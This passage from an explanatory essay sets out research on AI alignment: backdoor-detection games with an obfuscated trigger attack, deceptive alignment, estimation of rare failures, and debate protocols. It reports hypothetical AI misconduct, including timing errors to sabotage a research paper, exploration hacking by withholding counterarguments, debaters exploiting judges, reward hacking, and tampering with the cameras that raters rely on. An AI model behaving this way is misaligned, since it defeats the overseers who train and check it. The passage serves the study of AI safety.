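where Θ means that the true value lies between two constant multiples of the expression in brackets. Their proof gives the constants. If d is the VC dimension, every defender fails with probability at least ½(d − 1)ε against some attacker, up to a maximum of 1/2, and one defender fails with probability at most 15dε. For d = 1,000, this gives:

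| ε | Lowest possible failure rate | Failure rate the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−7 | at least 0.005% | at most 0.15% |
| 10^−6 | at least 0.05% | at most 1.5% |
| 10^−5 | at least 0.5% | at most 15% |
| 10^−4 | at least 5% | 50%, by guessing |
| 10^−3 | about 50% | 50%, by guessing |

A smaller ε helps the defender because it limits how much the attacker may change. It also makes the backdoor rarer, but the defender already has the suspicious input and does not need to search for it.

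The lower limit comes from an attack. The attacker takes 1,000 inputs on which F can produce every pattern of answers, and gives 999 of them probability ε each and the last one the rest. The attacker then chooses f to have a random pattern of answers on the 999, and flips the answer on the trigger to get f*. A random pattern with one answer flipped is still random, so the defender can only guess. With ε = 10^−5, the input is one of the 999 about 1% of the time, and a guess is wrong in half of those cases, so the defender is wrong about 0.5% of the time.

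The defence works by predicting what the original function would have answered. The defender draws random inputs from D, labels them with the function it was given, and uses a learning method to predict the answer on the suspicious input from those examples alone. If the function is f*, the examples will probably miss the few places where it differs from f, so the defender will predict f's answer. If the function's actual answer is different, that suggests a backdoor.

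The defender needs enough examples, m, to predict accurately, but few enough that they are unlikely to include an altered input. A 1994 method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth has an error rate of at most d/m on random inputs. With d = 1,000 and ε = 10^−6, the defender uses about 200,000 examples. The error rate is then at most 0.5%, and the chance that the examples include an altered input is at most 20%.

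To deal with the 20%, the defender repeats the procedure with fresh examples and takes a majority vote. With 2,000 repetitions, altered examples will almost never spoil enough votes to matter. Voting does not help in the same way with the 0.5%, because the suspicious input stays the same. If that input is hard to predict, most of the votes may be wrong. This raises the bound on the overall failure rate to three times 0.5%, or 1.5%, as in the table.

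Instead of retraining, the defender can draw a random function from F, with probability falling exponentially with distance from the function it was given, and check whether the two agree on the suspicious input. For a suitable starting distribution, this works almost as well and needs only one draw.

### Defenders with limited time

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time. Christiano and his co-authors call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time defender can reach any desired confidence, provided that ε is smaller than the inverse of some polynomial in the input length n and 1/δ.

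Many classes of functions are efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm, given random examples, will very probably find a rule that is almost always right. The defender can use that algorithm in place of the 1994 method, so every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

A class can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. In the random-oracle model, Christiano and colleagues construct a class of 2^n functions whose outputs look random. No efficient algorithm can learn them, but any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find an f* close enough to f. This example is rather artificial, and the UK AI Security Institute's list of research problems, *Information Theory and Cryptography*, still includes the search for a natural class with the same property.

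**Polynomial-size Boolean circuits** can compute anything that a program can compute in polynomial time on inputs of a fixed length, and they are essentially as expressive as neural networks. A defender with unlimited computing power can protect this class when ε is small enough, but an efficient defender cannot if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equally long programs with the same behaviour it came from. Early versions relied on the multilinear maps that cryptanalysts broke, but in 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai built one from well-studied assumptions.

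The attacker's original circuit computes a pseudorandom function, whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key. After seeing the trigger, the attacker "punctures" the key. The punctured key gives the right answer on every other input but reveals nothing about the answer on the trigger. The altered circuit uses the punctured key and has the wrong answer for the trigger written into it. The attacker obfuscates both circuits.

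The proof turns what the defender sees in one case into what it sees in the other, in three steps:

1. Start with the original circuit and a random input, and replace the input with the trigger. This changes nothing, because the trigger is also random.
2. Replace the circuit with one that uses the punctured key and has the right answer for the trigger written in. It behaves identically, so the obfuscation hides the change.
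3. Replace the right answer with the wrong one. Without the full key, nobody can feasibly tell the right answer from a random bit, so the defender cannot notice this either.

The altered circuit differs from the original on just one of the 2^n inputs, and no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. Techniques that usually protect secrets from an adversary are used here to hide the attacker's change from the defender.

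A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, using each bit's value to choose the next one, until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. When D makes all inputs equally likely, the defender only has to run the tree once, count how many different bits it checks, and reject if the count is high.

Suppose that on the trigger f checks 5 bits and f* checks 8. Together they check at most 13 different bits, and any input that matches the trigger on those bits reaches the same leaf in each tree as the trigger does. So f and f* differ on at least 1 in 2^13 inputs. If ε is 2^−40, the numbers of bits that f and f* check on the trigger must add up to at least 40. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most a 0.1% chance of reaching a leaf that takes 20 or more checks. So f almost certainly checks fewer than 20 bits on the trigger, which means f* must check more than 20. A defender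 who rejects any input that takes 20 or more checks is therefore wrong at most 0.1% of the time.

This defence examines how the tree reached its answer, without determining what the original tree would have answered. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic. They would like to find more of them, but an example by Thomas Read shows that the obvious approach, looking for a part of a formula that receives an unusual combination of values, can fail. The example starts with a formula that outputs 1 if the last two of 40 bits are both 1. Read found an altered version that also outputs 1 on a single trigger input, in which the last bit is 0 and all the others are 1. Every part of the altered formula receives every combination of values at least an eighth of the time on random inputs, so the defender would have to rewrite the formula before anything looked unusual.

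### How well a random trigger fits deceptive alignment

A deceptive model's trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning about whether it was still in training, rather than being random. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, where all four researchers worked, describes the random trigger as a simple stand-in for an asymmetry that is hard to formalise. An attacker with no restrictions always wins, but any particular restriction may be unrealistic.

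The post gives a reason to think that real cases fall within the range where defence is possible. A neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, and developers tend to use more training examples for larger models. If a deceptive model and an honest one differed on many of those examples, training would remove the deception, so ε is probably small compared with 1/VC.

The constants make this less reassuring. Suppose a model has a VC dimension of a billion and trains on 20 billion examples. With ε = 10^−10, the two models would differ on about two examples, which might not be enough to remove the behaviour. But 15dε is then 1.5, so the theorem guarantees nothing better than a guess. With ε = 10^−12, the theorem limits the failure rate to 1.5%, but each of the 2,000 votes would need 200 billion examples. Learning often works much better than VC theory predicts, so a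 version with fewer examples might still succeed.

A more serious problem is that the voting defence depends on the trigger being random. The prediction method is accurate on inputs drawn from D, and the game draws its trigger from D. If D is the training data and the trigger is a news report from after training ended, examples from D may be of little use for predicting how an honest model would respond. The Alignment Research Center adds that training a new model from scratch could produce deception again for the same reasons. Picking a nearby function may not help either, if deceptive strategies are simpler or more general than honest ones. The theorem is therefore much better evidence about backdoors that somebody inserts than about deception that arises in training.

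The impossibility result for circuits is also imperfect evidence about trained models. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce an obfuscated circuit with a punctured key. But people still understand little of what happens inside most neural networks, so a trigger could be hidden in a trained model in a less exact way. A developer also has information that the defender in the game lacks, such as a record of how training shaped the model. That record might serve the same purpose as the full key, which would let anyone compute the original answer on the trigger and compare it with the circuit's output.

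The researchers therefore propose changing the game. One version would let the defender see every step of the attacker's computation, to represent a developer who watches training. Another would let the attacker choose the trigger, as long as it met some condition that took a lot of computation to check. An AI system might similarly wait for evidence that would be hard for its developers to fake.

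### Estimating rare failures from a model's weights

The Alignment Research Center has since worked mainly on the related problem of estimating how often a model will fail when failures are too rare to find by testing. If a model fails on one in 100 million inputs, a developer who tries 65,000 will almost certainly see no failures, but the model would still fail about ten times in a billion requests.

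Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on small language models with one to four layers. They chose words or word fragments that a model outputs with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and measured the true probabilities by running the model on about 4 billion random inputs. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs.

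The most accurate methods searched for inputs that produced the rare output, then corrected for having chosen them deliberately. But these methods fail if nobody can find such an input, as with a well-hidden trigger. Another method, which needed no examples of the rare output, recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, split each record into two parts, and recombined the parts to simulate about 4 billion cases. It was less accurate but still better than random testing.

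Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, criticise the recombination method and the earlier work's scoring. The method assumes that the parts it recombines are independent, and it tends to overestimate rare events when they are not. The scoring adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be broken into six steps that each have a probability of 1/10. This method was often more accurate, but the older one could still score better when underestimates were treated as much worse than overestimates, as they might be in a safety audit.

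In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running the network. They study multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with random weights. Their program starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes the averages, the correlations and some finer details. They prove that, for high accuracy and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes longer by a factor proportional to the network's width.

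The method did especially well on rare events. In a network with four hidden layers of 256 units each, it used about as much computation as 5,695 test runs. Its typical error was under 30% even for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, which 5,695 test runs would usually miss. But in networks with eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

If this worked for trained models, a developer could detect a rare failure without ever seeing an input that caused it, and could train the model to lower the estimate. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that this should catch deceptive alignment during training even if the model behaves well on every training input. But the current method relies on the weights being random. Training gives them structure, and the estimator would need a way to identify which structure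 matters. A public contest with at least $100,000 in prizes also concerns random networks, and its host, AIcrowd, calls the problem for trained networks "remarkably hard".

Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account, explains how the organisation hopes to get this information. Because a finished model could in principle be obfuscated, the plan is to record new structure as training adds it. According to the account, the researchers do not yet fully understand any nontrivial example of such structure. They also need a mathematical function that scores how good a model's outputs are, much like φ, but have recently spent very little time on it. No one has found a precise statement of the more general goal of detecting when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons.

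Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the work as two bets. The first is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds. He sees about a 10% chance of achieving the most ambitious goals before AI systems make the researchers' own work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

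## Debate between AI systems as an interactive proof

In the backdoor game, the defender must judge a suspicious model without help. Debate gives the judge a second AI system, which earns a reward for exposing the first one's mistakes. The idea comes from interactive proofs, in which a party with little computing power checks the claims of a much more powerful party it does not trust.

### How a weak verifier checks a strong prover

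Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the 1980s. An early example uses the same mathematics as the Goldwasser–Micali encryption scheme. Suppose a prover knows the prime factors of 77 and a verifier does not. The prover wants to convince the verifier that 6 is not a square modulo 77.

1. The verifier picks a random r and tosses a coin. It sends r² mod 77 for heads and 6r² mod 77 for tails.
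2. The prover says how the coin landed.

If 6 is not a square, the verifier sends a square only after heads, so the prover can always tell how the coin landed. If 6 were a square, the verifier would send a random square either way, and the prover could only guess. A lying prover would pass 20 rounds with probability 2^−20, about one in a million, however much computing power it had.

In an interactive proof, an honest prover convinces the verifier of a true statement with at least a stated probability (completeness), and any prover convinces it of a false one with at most a stated probability (soundness). In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that a polynomial-time verifier can check any computation that needs only a polynomial amount of memory, even one that takes exponential time.

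These methods need a mathematically precise task. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the main theorems behind them become false when the computation can consult a black box, such as a person's judgement. This matters for alignment because no program can evaluate φ, the predicate that defines good behaviour. The paper shows that efficient checking is still possible if two provers compete.

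### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a competition between two AI systems. Both answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Developers would train both systems to win. A trained system could then answer questions without a debate.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this line of argument, not every argument for and against each place. If both debaters choose their best replies, this one line is evidence about how all the others would have gone.

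The same principle lets a judge check a very long computation. Suppose Alice states the result of a computation of 2^40 steps, about a trillion, and Bob says she is wrong. A judge who needed one second for each step would take about 35,000 years to repeat the work. Instead:

1. Alice states what the computation had produced halfway through, after 2^39 steps.
2. Bob says which half contains a mistake.
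3. They do the same with that half, and continue until a single step is left, which takes 40 rounds.
4. The judge carries out that step and compares the result with Alice's.

A smaller case shows why this works. Alice claims that doubling 1 eight times modulo 101 gives 55, but the correct result is 54. She truthfully gives 16 as the value after four steps, so Bob disputes the second half. She truthfully gives 64 after six steps, so he disputes the last two. She then gives 78 as the value after seven steps, because doubling 78 gives 55. Bob disputes the step from 64 to 78, and the judge finds that doubling 64 gives 27. If Alice had said 27, Bob would have disputed the last step instead. Whenever a stretch starts with a correct value and ends with a wrong one, one of its halves does too, so Bob can always narrow a false result down to a single wrong step. If Alice tells the truth throughout,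 every step Bob could choose is correct.

"AI Safety via Debate" proves that, with optimal play, debate can settle any question in the class that Shamir's theorem covers. A judge who only checks one proposed answer can settle only questions whose answers have short proofs. This result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the example, Bob has to know the correct value at every midpoint, so he must do all 2^40 steps himself. The halving method also fails if the computation involves chance, because two honest runs could differ.

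For debates in ordinary language, the proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this an empirical question. In a first test, a program identified handwritten digits from six pixels of each image. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them.

### Doubly-efficient debate

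The 2023 paper limits the honest debater to polynomial time but still allows the dishonest one unlimited computation. Completeness requires that if a claim is true, an honest Alice wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. Soundness requires that if the claim is false, an honest Bob keeps Alice's probability of winning to at most s. The definition requires c to be above 1/2 and s to be below 1/2.

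In the simplest version, Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to one mistake, and the judge checks only that step. When a step calls for human judgement, the debaters predict what people would say, and the judge asks real people only if that step is disputed. The number of human judgements therefore stays constant however long the computation is.

People disagree, so in another version Alice predicts what fraction of them will give each answer. For example, she might leave a study out of a review because she expects three quarters of raters to find a serious flaw in it. If Bob disputes her prediction, the judge asks a sample of raters. Small errors in many predictions could add up, so the theorem assumes that changing the probability of every human answer by at most x changes the probability of the final outcome by less than Kx. The number of human judgements then depends on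 K² but not on the length of the computation, and the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that percentage.

"Constant" can still be large. With the constants printed in the protocol, K = 1 already requires about 20 million human judgements of the disputed step. (A machine-checked version of the theorem uses different constants.)

Alice must also write out an argument that people could check in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be infeasibly long even when an AI system's own reasoning is short. The halving method avoids writing everything out, but it works only if Bob can tell which part is wrong.

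### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics questions. The debates revealed the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which dishonest debaters could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where.

A version of their cryptographic example uses RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit number with two secret prime factors. A fast test shows that the number is not prime. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none between X and the square root of RSA-2048. One of these two claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably identify the false one in every round could factor the number.

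Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would fool a judge, because the judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They worry more about the physics arguments, for which they found no telltale sign. A dishonest debater can build such an argument by choosing subclaims that sound relevant and would each have about a 50% chance of being true if the main answer were wrong. After ten such subclaims, the debater has probably assumed about five falsehoods, which is usually enough to support the wrong answer.

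The honest opponent can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which a dishonest critic can also say about a long, correct argument. If a false argument has a million steps and one flaw, a judge who checks 1,000 steps at random has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can trust essentially only what that debater could have verified. The difficulty of problems like factoring, which cryptography uses to protect secrets, here helps a dishonest debater defend a false claim.

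### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the requirement that Bob find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each combination of true and false subclaims. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and a person judges the last one. Alice gains if Bob's estimate is wrong in the direction she predicted and loses if it is wrong in the other direction.

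Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. She is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1 each time, but the tenth time she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. In the earlier kind of debate, Bob would have had to name the false subclaim, and a guess would have been wrong nine times out of ten.

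A dishonest Bob could give the same answer when all ten subclaims are true. Each estimate would be off by only 0.1, yet together they would imply that Alice's main claim is false. The protocol therefore gives a useful guarantee only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong.

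Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most do. Overturning that claim would require a quarter of the favourable studies to be wrong, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. But a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 100, and a 1% chance of error in each step could make the whole proof certain to fail. Such a proof would usually lose the debate even if it were valid. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors suggest that debaters could submit mathematical subclaims to a proof assistant such as Lean instead.

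For a question broken down over d levels, an honest Alice with a stable argument has an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. If Alice is sometimes wrong, some Bob can hold her average reward to at most

(the fraction of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

A smaller η requires a larger Bob. With ten subclaims at each of five levels and ρ = 4, the honest reward is at least 1/4,096. If η is a tenth of that, the theorem's limit on Bob's size is about 4.5 × 10^20 times the length of the question, before an unspecified constant. The argument would have only 100,000 final steps, so checking all of them would take far less computation. The bound guarantees a saving over checking every step only for extremely long arguments that are also very stable.

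The theorem proves that a suitable Bob exists, but the proof constructs him with a procedure that cannot be run in practice because it needs the true answers. As with the pair of messages in Bellare's HMAC proof, proving that Bob exists does not give a practical way to find him, so training would have to use another method.

The main theorem was wrong in an earlier version because stability was defined incorrectly. Three of the six researchers found and corrected the mistake, and the current text dates from July 2026. The central idea still held after the correction, as it did with session keys and signatures.

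The protocols differ in what they assume:

| | Original debate | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover–estimator debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge** | Always judges the final step correctly | May vary at random but not err systematically | Judges the final subclaim correctly |
| **Computing power** | Unlimited for both sides | Polynomial for the honest side, unlimited for the liar | Limited for both, but more for Bob than for Alice |
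| **Argument** | Any length, but no chance events | Short enough to write out in full | Stable, with subclaims that Alice can answer |
| **Training** | Finds optimal play | Finds the honest winning strategy | Reaches an equilibrium in which Bob plays his best reply to Alice |

### Experiments with people and models as judges

None of these theorems covers a judge whom a debater can systematically mislead. Several experiments have tested how well real judges do, usually by comparing debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for one answer.

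*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, using judges with differing beliefs. Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. After debate, language models that imitated particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy, a change that could easily be due to chance. When groups of judges cast weighted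 votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These are improvements, but a coin toss would score 50%, and a training signal that is wrong two times in five would often reward a model for something other than honesty.

The results for model judges were mixed. Without any instructions about prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance. The mixed results matter because people are too slow and expensive to judge most debates, so developers would need to use models.

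*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with consultancy, which has no critic, debate raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, by 14 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models. With a simpler prompt, one of those gains fell to 7 points. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them.

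Almost all the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect. The theorems get their power from many rounds that narrow a dispute down, and these experiments did not test that kind of debate. They also used models not trained to win debates. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that did train models this way. One found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary AI feedback (reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a model is graded). In the other, training improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

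### Combining a guarantee with other evidence

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute set out a plan to use theorems like these as one part of an argument that a system is safe. The theorems, which it calls asymptotic guarantees, show that a training process with enough resources, such as good human data and a large enough network, will produce a system that meets some specification. The institute wants to combine them with tests of the model's behaviour, evidence from inside the model, and reasons to believe that training converges. It thinks tests of current models may be too weak on their own and full formal verification may be too hard.

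Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work through an example. An AI system does research for its developer inside an isolated datacentre. It runs for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a paper, and then the developer resets everything. The developer would have to establish four things:

- Training has taught the system to play the debate game almost optimally.
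- A system that plays almost optimally gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
- That fraction stays below some ε while the system is in use, because training continues.
- Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The largest gap is in the claim about training. A model might avoid certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, a debater might always withhold a good counterargument that it did not want people to learn. Nobody yet knows how to rule this out. Human bias is another gap, because debaters can learn to exploit it and more training will not average it out. Buhl and her co-authors say that the argument is not strong with current techniques. The Alignment Project's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists both gaps among the problems that the project's fund of over £15 million is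 meant to help solve. It also includes the question of whether anyone can construct a suitable estimator in polynomial time.

Even if every gap were closed, the guarantee would allow errors at a rate of ε. Learning theory usually treats these errors as random, but UK AISI warns that a sufficiently advanced model might choose when they happen. Suppose ε is 1% and the system takes 1,000 actions in a run, making about ten errors, and that it can falsify the paper's main result only if three particular actions go wrong. If errors were random and independent, all three would go wrong in one run in a million. A model that could choose when to err could make all three go wrong in every run, using only three of its ten errors.

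Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error does as much harm as possible. They try to show that sabotage would take more bad actions than the model could get away with in one run, partly because a separately trained checker would debate the paper several times before anyone used it. This works only where a few errors cannot do serious harm, and they accept that the most dangerous systems will probably not meet that condition. With a typical cryptographic margin of 2^−40, the chance of even one error in 1,000 actions would be less than one in a billion, so a model would have almost no errors to use for sabotage, but nobody could confirm so low a rate by testing alone.

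## Arguments over whether alignment can follow cryptography

Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer who studies hidden flaws in neural networks, says such work reminds him of cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains that people were then building working systems without a comprehensive theory. Alignment may simply be at the same early stage. Other researchers think the two problems are too different for the comparison to help, or that cryptography's history is a reason for pessimism.

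### Stories about how a method might fail

In 2021 Paul Christiano, who later worked on the backdoor game, explained how he looks for alignment methods. He proposes a way to train an AI system, then tries to think of a plausible story in which the system comes to deceive people and resist correction. If he can, he changes or abandons the method.

For example, developers might train a system to predict what its cameras will show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan whose video should get the best rating. In Christiano's story, the system understands the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan that tampers with the cameras so they show something better than any real outcome, and the raters prefer that plan. Developers could give the raters AI assistants to point out what they missed. But the system might have learned facts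 through a search so large that no assistant could retrace it, in which case the tampering would stay hidden.

Christiano compared telling stories about how an alignment method might fail with early cryptography, when people told stories about how somebody might learn something about a secret. Those stories gradually turned into definitions such as semantic security. Researchers on interactive proofs also worked with loose ideas of "cheating" before they had formal ones. He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He expected convincing arguments and some years of people looking for a failure and finding none, rather than a literal proof of safety.

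The goal is to find a method x that is safe in every plausible situation y. Some programming tools solve problems of this form the way Christiano does. They find an x that handles a short list of situations, search for a y in which x fails, add that y to the list and start again. If the search for y is exhaustive, finding nothing proves that x works. A person who cannot think of a failure story has proved much less. By itself, Christiano's method therefore resembles the cycle of attacking and patching ciphers before 1982. He suggests that once researchers can't think of any more failure stories, they should look for an argument that none can exist, which would serve as the equivalent of a security proof.

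### Is cryptography's record discouraging?

A commenter whom the comparison had made much more pessimistic asked Christiano why it had not done the same to him, and what he would do if nobody could produce alignment proofs or be confident in their definitions and assumptions. Wei Dai, who proposed the early digital currency b-money, learned a similar lesson from a career in cryptography. Dai writes in *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge* that security proofs are often impossible, or flawed because they use the wrong assumptions or models, and that the flaws can be extremely hard to find.

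Christiano replied that he wasn't sure, and that he might become more pessimistic if someone showed him analyses that had failed in subtle and surprising ways. In his experience, theorists can easily describe hypothetical attacks on practical systems, and the attacks remain possible mainly because people give security a low priority. He expected that someone with his theoretical background could quickly find attacks that a typical proof does not rule out. He also doubted the comparison, because alignment seemed to him more about not creating an adversary than about resisting one.

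The history of deployed protocols supports much of what he says about practical systems. The 2006 TLS standard described the timing difference that Lucky Thirteen later exploited, but dismissed it as too small. Cryptographers had described the attack on Let's Encrypt's draft protocol 16 years before it mattered. Christiano suggested SSH as a test and guessed that somebody already knew of a material weakness in its security proof. That was true of the 2002 proof, but only because researchers had published an attack in 2009, and until then experts had shared the assumption that made the attack possible.

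The flawed proofs are harder for him to explain. The error in OAEP's proof went unnoticed for seven years and the one in OCB2's for 14, although both schemes were prominent. He said subtle failures like these might change his mind. Even the attacks that people foresaw offer limited reassurance, since an AI developer in a hurry might also give a hypothetical failure low priority.

### Nobody can compute who has won

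A program can determine who won an encryption game, but not who won a game based on φ, the predicate for good behaviour. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped to define semantic security, originally hoped to apply cryptographic tools to alignment. But she told Quanta Magazine that she did not know what aligning a system with human values meant, "since human values seem to be a moving target" (*Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*, 2025).

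The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, points out that theorems about interactive proofs apply only when there is a mathematical statement to verify. He suggests that formalising "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" may be most of the problem. A contributor to the online discussion *why theorems a brief defence* also thinks that formulating the right theorem is probably harder than proving it.

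Christiano's method has the same difficulty. Another researcher objected that one story could defeat every proposal: nobody fully controls what a network learns or how it will behave in new situations. Christiano wanted more concrete stories, but agreed that deciding when a story is concrete enough takes judgement.

Alignment could be defined even if people's values change. Semantic security covers every fact about a message, so it still applies if people change their minds about which facts to hide. A definition of alignment could likewise refer to whatever the user intends at the time. But a referee for alignment would have to know what the user intended, while the encryption challenger doesn't need to know which facts matter to the sender.

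A better reply is to replace alignment with a stricter property that is easier to define. Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* calls a definition "tight" if it covers the danger and more, so that ruling out everything it covers also rules out the danger. Suppose a model behaves well in training but pursues a harmful goal afterwards. Demski suggests treating this as an ordinary generalisation error, in which a model that did well on its training examples does badly on new ones. A strong enough guarantee against all such errors would exclude the harmful ones without anyone having to define betrayal. The indistinguishability game is strict in the same way, because it counts any detectable difference between ciphertexts as a break, even one that would harm nobody.

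But the guarantee would have to be extremely strong, because a deceptive system could save its few permitted errors for the decisions that matter most, as in the safety case based on debate. Demski considers giving important errors more weight, but then somebody has to say which decisions are important. Counting errors also requires knowing the correct answers. In the backdoor game these come from the original function, which a developer training a new model does not have.

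### Developers train networks instead of designing them

A cryptographer chooses every step of a scheme, and the security proof relies on those choices. Similarly, a programmer can prove that a sorting program works by showing why each step brings the list closer to being in order, without trying every possible list. AI developers instead choose a training procedure, which sets billions of numbers in a network, and they usually cannot say what each number is for.

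One researcher, in an argument with a colleague, sees the lack of proofs as a sign that developers don't understand their systems. An engineer can add a margin of safety by making a beam twice as strong as it needs to be, and a cryptographer can add one by lengthening a key, but an AI developer doesn't know which quantity to increase. The colleague replied that car makers rely on crash tests, and that testers can recognise clear cases of deception without a formal definition. The first researcher answered that crash tests check designs whose principles engineers already understand, so they mostly catch mistakes and overlooked effects. That describes engineering tests fairly, but it doesn't show that only a proof can provide this understanding.

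Some researchers hope that the preference of many training methods for simple models could take the place of design. A deceptive model needs its own goal and a plan as well as the ability to do its task, so it might always be more complicated than an honest one. If so, choosing the simplest model that does the task would exclude deceptive models. Demski doubts this, because a model that predicts what people write already has to represent goals and plans, so deception might add very little complexity.

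Penalising slow models may not help either. On one common measure, doubling a model's running time counts the same as adding one bit to its description. A million extra steps of scheming would then add at most about 20 bits, since 2^20 is roughly a million. A model that had to control traffic for years could also spread those steps over its normal work.

A more promising approach is to put networks that nobody understands inside a procedure that somebody has designed. A proof assistant rejects an invalid proof however an AI agent came up with it. This works only for tasks whose answers a program can check, but Demski discusses a procedure that does not have this limit:

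1. Train 100 models from different starting points.
2. Give an answer only if all 100 agree on it.
3. Otherwise, ask a person and discard the models that were wrong.

If at least one model is harmless and always correct, the others can only agree with it or block the answer, so they cannot make the system give a bad answer. The argument resembles the one for hybrid encryption, which keeps a key secret as long as one of its two components is unbroken.

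This approach depends on the assumption that at least one model is not deceptive. If each model had an independent 50% chance of being deceptive, all 100 would be deceptive with probability 2^−100. But models trained on the same data by the same method may share a flaw. If a single cause has a 5% chance of making every model deceptive, adding more models does not reduce that chance. Hybrid encryption avoids a shared weakness by combining schemes based on different kinds of mathematics, but nobody knows how to make trained models differ as reliably. One bad model can also block every useful answer until a person intervenes.

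Aaronson describes a conjecture of Christiano's about whether undesigned networks have properties that people could ever prove. Consider a network that turns 2n bits into n numbers, and call an output bad if all n numbers are negative. If the weights are random, each number is negative about half the time, so an output is bad with probability 2^−n. There are 2^(2n) possible inputs, so the expected number of bad outputs is

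2^(2n) × 2^−n = 2^n.

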